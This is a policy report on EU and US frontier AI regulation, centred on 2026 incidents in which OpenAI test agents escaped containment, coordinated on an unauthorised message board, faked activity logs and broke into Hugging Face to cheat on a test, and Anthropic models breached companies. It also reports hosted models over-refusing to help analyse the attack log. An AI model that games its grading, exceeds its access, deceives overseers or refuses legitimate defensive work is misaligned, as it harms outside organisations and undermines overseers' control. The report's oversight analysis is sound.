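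*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. It must first present its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. It considers commitments under the Code when setting the amount, which gives companies another reason to sign.

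On 24 August 2026, about three weeks after these powers began, the Commission sent its first general information requests, separately from its questions about particular incidents. Such requests are a practical start for a new regulator because the companies have to gather most of the evidence. They also give the Commission a written record to compare with later reports and incidents. If a developer says it monitors every agent and an incident then shows otherwise, the Commission could fine it for the false statement.

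The Omnibus gave the AI Office a similar role for AI systems. The office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including many uses in policing and finance. The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, order them to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate.

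### Staffing and reliance on developers

The AI Office needs people who can test the most capable models and recognise a weak safety argument. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 people working on the Act in total. They praised the existing staff but warned that there were too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. They recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, like those at the UK AI Security Institute.

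The UK institute and the EU's AI Office have opposite weaknesses. The UK institute has experienced testers but depends on companies' cooperation. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but that power is of little use if no one is available to examine the model. The Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, though its own staff still have to choose the right model and understand the results.

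The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but does not set a staffing level and leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also increased the office's workload. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but this will not pay for routine checks that find nothing wrong.

The number of models could also grow faster than the staff. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The drafting experts assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 developers, but according to estimates, hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The experts urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider models' abilities as well as computation. Otherwise, staff might spend their time on reports about models well behind the frontier.

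A larger staff would still depend heavily on what developers tell it. The developer chooses most of the trigger points, defines the tiers, carries out or commissions the tests and decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is partly unavoidable because the developer knows the model best and can test it before anyone else. But the developer also loses money when it delays a release, so its judgement needs independent checks.

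Except in limited circumstances, the Code requires developers to use outside evaluators before release and include any available reports from them in the Model Report. The Model Report must also contain at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If a model fails in 1% of cases, there is about a 95% chance that none of the five will show it. But the examples can still expose a badly designed test, such as one in which the model misunderstood the task or gave up too soon.

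The AI Office also receives the Model Report without the redactions that companies make for the public, except where national security law requires them. Seeing the redacted material can change a reader's judgement, as it did when METR saw the examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. An unredacted report still contains only what the company has found and chosen to include, so the AI Office should occasionally repeat an important test itself. It could focus on cases where a company's reasoning depends on a single safeguard or where outside evaluators disagree with the company.

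The Code will need updating too. Its drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. Until the Code is updated, keeping the standard current depends on the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods. Meeting that requirement takes knowledge of the state of the art, and when few outsiders have examined a model, the best-informed people will usually work for its developer.

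## How AI incidents in 2026 led to new safeguards and official questions

The AI Office's reliance on what developers tell it became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies were testing the agents at the time, and AI laws barely cover testing. OpenAI changed its safeguards within weeks, mostly voluntarily. European officials are still deciding whether to open formal investigations.

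### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Some of the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would raise their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers described this as the first real case of people losing control of an AI system, a danger researchers had discussed for years.

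Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the keys and passwords that give access to a service). The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets but was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, advised users to replace their own access tokens and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

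The immediate harm was therefore limited. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

Over-refusal also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The experience suggests that developers need a quick way to give victims of an attack wider access to their models, since a week-long approval process is of little use while an intruder is in the network. Hugging Face did not conclude that hosted models should have weaker safeguards.

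### OpenAI's response and its legal basis

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The table shows what followed and whether a law required it.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | No US law required it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, and new safeguards | OpenAI's choice |
| 26 August | Outside researchers publish their investigation, and OpenAI publishes a technical report the same week | OpenAI's choice |
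| September | OpenAI sets out its approach to safety cases | OpenAI's choice |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's choice |
| October and November | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | The EU AI Act, though lawyers dispute its reach |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes further safeguards | OpenAI's choice |

California and New York require reports only of incidents that threaten far greater harm, and Booth found no law on the security of models that companies use internally. OpenAI plans to add its August safeguards to the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that the company could later loosen.

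The August changes mainly closed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its largest training runs and the models its staff were using, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning in which the models can use tools.

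OpenAI also began to isolate model-written code more strictly and to arrange its networks so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It changed its training too, because the models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Its reward signals should now do more to discourage a model from exploiting weaknesses in how it is graded. The training change matters because researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

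These measures slowed OpenAI's work. Besides the two-week pause, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

They were also incomplete. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI explains that it paused again in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company had started to strengthen its network controls only weeks earlier, so either the new controls failed or they did not yet cover that model. OpenAI has since adopted a simpler rule that frontier training runs have no live internet access. In July, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has audited systems for nuclear plants, had told Booth that these plants often cut critical systems off from the internet altogether, and that technology companies' standards are very different.

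The November measures include a central control that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

The 35-second figure covers only the last step of the response. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An unclear case could therefore run for about an hour before anyone gives the order. That would still be much better than in July, when the attack continued over a weekend.

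### Safety cases

OpenAI is now adopting safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Industries such as nuclear power relied on them long before AI companies took an interest in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that a safety case applies to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe to sell as a chatbot does not show that it is safe to test on hacking tasks.

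A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims that staff can check. For a test like the one in July, the main claim might be that the models will not harm anyone outside the company. The smaller claims could be that the models have no route to the internet, that monitoring would detect them if they found one, and that staff would stop them in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out and the times staff took to respond in drills. The safety case also lists the assumptions behind the argument and the events that would invalidate it.

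Writing such a case before the July test would probably have shown that there was no good evidence for the claim about monitoring, because the monitoring did not cover that kind of test. A capability threshold might not have helped, since it does not show whether the existing safeguards work together.

However, a safety case can make weak evidence look rigorous. The company that wants to start the training run chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and usually judges the result. OpenAI's safety cases do not need anyone else's approval. A safety case may also leave out an escape route that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI did not expect its models to behave as they did in July. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support outside organisations in this field and consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. A regulator could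 then reject a poor argument before a run begins.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI faced strong pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported that on 29 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the break-in, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement. OpenAI promised to give more detail after an internal review.

It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

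Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list several warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and a fault on the board led to a security incident on 5 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what had happened. A faster way to halt the models would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody had connected the warnings and decided that a halt was necessary.

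The investigators could check only part of OpenAI's account. They had well over a thousand long transcripts, more than 50 per person per day, and over a million message board entries. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although Sol was one of the models involved. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. OpenAI also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first warning in May.

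OpenAI still deserves some credit for allowing METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Without their work, the public would know much less about the missed warnings. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argued afterwards that nobody should have to rely on a company to volunteer for an investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent investigators look for the causes of the most serious ones.

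### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The European inquiry concerns these three break-ins. In April, Anthropic had disclosed an earlier episode in which a Mythos model gained unauthorised access during internal use. That episode came to light when the model emailed a researcher.

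OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public, according to officials cited in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August. By September its tone was sharper, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with particular incidents. However, a recall would not have affected the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never released it.

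On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to AI developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

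The Commission followed up in November with new questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions went further than those in October. The Commission asked for the total number of break-ins, and it can fine companies for misleading answers, so leaving any out is risky. It also asked what has changed, which gives it a written account of each company's new safeguards. If a company later drops one, officials can ask why.

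On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the EU could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not concluded that either company broke the law.

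### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*. OpenAI's technical report describes the main model in the Hugging Face incident as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

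The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected some of its customers in the EU.

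The comparison explains why an escape matters to people outside the company, but it does not settle what the Act means. A legislature can regulate laboratories and accidental releases without calling every escaped virus a product. The Commission's reading would also make responsibility under the Act depend heavily on luck. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose model escaped and affected the EU would be held responsible.

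The Commission may have a stronger argument based on the models already on the market, because Article 55 covers risks from their development as well as their use. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on models other than the main prototype. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to offer in a limited preview in June. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, it would find it harder to claim the exemption for Sol's part in the attack.

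That argument would still not cover most of the agents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but this would require a broad reading of the law. If the EU wants to supervise dangerous tests before anything escapes, it would be safer to amend the Act to cover them explicitly.

### The Code's definition of a serious incident

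The Hugging Face break-in does not fit most of the harms that count as serious incidents under the Code of Practice. Nobody died, and there is no evidence of serious harm to anyone's health or of lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. A loss of customer data might raise questions about the right to privacy, but Hugging Face had not established such a loss when it published its notice.

The event fits the category of a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents entered another company's systems without permission, took credentials and moved through several internal networks. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and warn its users. A similar break-in by a human would normally count as serious, even if the damage was limited.

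If the Code applied, OpenAI would have had five days to send its first report. Around 18 July it worked out that its models were responsible, so the deadline would have been around 23 July. It informed the Commission before its public announcement on 21 July, so it may have met the deadline if the briefing contained everything a first report must.

The warnings from May and June came before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have reported that breach at the time. But under the Code, a near miss can also oblige a developer to update its Model Report, and an agent that reaches the internet without permission would probably qualify. A prototype that a company never plans to sell may have no Model Report to update, so the regulator could learn of the danger only after the model had harmed someone.

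### How much incidents teach companies and regulators

The summer's events can support an optimistic view of learning from incidents. OpenAI announced a pause, wider monitoring and stricter isolation four weeks after its disclosure, whereas a new law would probably have taken years. The incident also revealed a risk that a committee could not easily have foreseen, since few people would have thought to require monitoring of a message board that the agents were not supposed to have.

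A real failure also allowed the European Commission to ask precise questions about containment. The Commission says its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and related technical developments. Within three months, the EU's supervision of named companies covered a danger that many people had considered hypothetical.

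But OpenAI learned little from incidents until one of them harmed an outsider. An employee told Booth that similar escapes had been happening inside the company for a while and that staff tried to patch each one. OpenAI began monitoring every test involving tools only after the break-in had become public and the company was under pressure from customers, researchers and officials. Publicity may therefore have influenced that decision as much as the technical lesson did.

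Safeguards designed after an accident also tend to protect mainly against a repeat of it. OpenAI extended its monitoring to tests because its models had escaped from a test, and it cut training off from the internet after another model had gained access. Both changes are sensible, but neither would do much to stop an agent from misusing access its user has deliberately given it. Having OpenAI's own models continually attack the containment is more promising, because this may reveal a weakness that has not yet caused an accident. Safety cases could also reveal such weaknesses if reviewers are free to reject them.

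The greater weakness is that disclosure is voluntary. Virkkunen's expert advisers warned that many incidents may go unreported, and METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which announced serious break-ins, now face possible investigations and fines. A company that kept quiet about a similar event might face neither. If regulators penalize companies for disclosing incidents and rarely detect the ones that are concealed, companies will learn to investigate less and disclose later.

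The Commission can reduce this problem by asking every leading developer the same questions, as it began to do with its general requests in August, and by treating quick disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine. It also needs ways to check the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and other organisations pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results.

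A duty to report near misses would be especially useful because it would work even when no outside victim had noticed any damage. OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had been required to tell a regulator, someone outside the company could have asked in June whether other agents had the same access.

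## Frontier AI laws in California and New York, and the federal dispute

California already requires AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but both laws leave out most incidents that hurt nobody. The laws deal mainly with disclosure, requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. President Donald Trump's administration wants a single national standard to replace state AI laws, so developers cannot be sure how long these rules will last.

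### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after release.

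A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover the homework developer from the earlier examples if it simply built its chatbot on another company's model.

A computing threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it may become a poor guide to danger. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model with fewer operations and fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology therefore has to review the main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes to the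 definitions, and the legislature would have to enact them.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer has to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

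The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks from models the developer uses internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This allows a developer to loosen a promise as long as it does so publicly.

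A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat similar updates differently.

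Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that requiring companies to report assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, because companies then have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

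SB 53 mainly requires a developer to disclose its safety practices and follow them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the state does not tell it which safeguards to use.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million.

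The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since precise promises are easier to break. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI disputes this and describes the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework as ambiguous. If a framework's wording is ambiguous, a regulator could have trouble proving that the company violated it.

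Employees may be the first to notice a breach. If staff who work on critical safety incidents tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious public danger, SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

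A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury
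- harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind does not include deception in a test designed to bring it out.

If thieves stole the weights of a leading model, California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. The delay matters because the state could warn likely targets only before the thieves used the model. SB 53's employee protections use a slightly broader definition of an incident, which includes thefts that cause property damage, but that definition does not apply to the company's own reports.

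The public cannot tell how many reports California has received, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of them for the governor and legislature, without identifying the companies.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in counted

The July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, shows how these definitions apply. It injured nobody and caused damage far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each of that category's conditions soon after the attack and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

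The first condition is that the model used deception to get around its developer's controls. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found in their investigation that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to show.

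The exception for tests probably does not apply either. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena read the exception this way, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes of catastrophe, and several hundred agents had just carried one out. A court could reasonably decide either way.

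California officials decided that the incident was not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". That was about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the agents' deception, but the office still defended the law's narrow scope in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

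In practice, a break-in that hurts no one is not a reportable incident unless the model also deceived its developer and showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must judge whether both conditions are met, often before anyone has investigated properly. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information. They propose requiring reports of unexpected events, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when no one has been harmed.

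They also want the reports to contain more. California requires a report to include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have met these requirements without revealing how hard the test environment was to escape or how long the company took to notice the attack.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final law as close to California's, with a few important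 differences.

The original RAISE Act applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Lawmakers also agreed on a $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that frontier developers will have to file disclosures, and large ones must also publish frameworks and follow them.

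New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The paper also describes a new state office with the power to make rules. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

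| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review every year | Publish and follow |
| Definition of a critical safety incident | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Same |
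| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Main authorities | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How officials can update the rules | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | New regulations |

Suppose a developer discovers on the morning of 4 January 2027 that it has lost control of a frontier model and that someone has died as a result. It must report to New York by the morning of 7 January and to California by 19 January. If other people are still in danger, it must also alert an appropriate authority in California by 5 January. If the EU's Code of Practice applies, the report under the Code is due by 14 January. A company operating in all three places will probably prepare for the earliest deadline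 and reuse the report.

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped in July, because its definition of an incident is the same as California's. Arnold and Llerena found the same definition in Illinois's SB 315. All three states might therefore receive no official report of a similar break-in.

New York's power to make rules may be more useful than its deadline. The new office could, for example, ask for more detailed reports without waiting for the legislature. It would probably struggle to remove the injury requirement, because a regulation generally cannot override a definition in the statute it carries out.

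### Investigations and new bills in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the office that receives incident reports. In August he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta considers developers legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models, both during testing and after release.

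Bonta can also use other California laws, because SB 53 leaves companies' duties under them in place. His subpoena can produce much more information than an incident report. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, so the Hugging Face attack was one of many events worth examining.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false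 sense of security.

The incident also led OpenAI to ask California, on 21 August, to strengthen the law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also reports.

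OpenAI's proposal would close a large gap but leave a smaller one. It defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count, but an agent that reached the internet without permission and attacked no one might not. OpenAI's staff saw that warning sign in May.

In September, OpenAI supported four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* notes that the company was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

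On 7 December, the first day of a new session, Californian lawmakers introduced a much larger set of bills, none of which is law yet. The package includes a temporary ban on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports two of the bills, which take very different approaches. He describes Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The government could later adjust the limits. SB 27 would control how fast companies develop AI, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain how they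 manage the risks.

### The executive branch's campaign against state laws

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute. A president cannot cancel them, but the administration can challenge them in court and withhold some federal money.

Trump chose this route in an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order sought one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase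 State* (2026) explains. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state laws.

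In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act while Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging it in court. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but the change suggests that federal pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling against it.

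The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September, it announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. Duball reports that the companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits, but the accord is not binding. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, played a large part in drafting the accord and called it "a start".

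### Congress after the November elections

The main proposals in Congress come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June, they published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody had formally introduced the draft by December.

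Obernolte and Trahan have introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" might protect some existing duties, but the bill could prevent a state from correcting a weak definition later. States would keep their general laws and their rules on deployers and children's safety.

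The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect state laws to keep differing but think the new Congress could create a federal standard. On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she calls floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and states can go further. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

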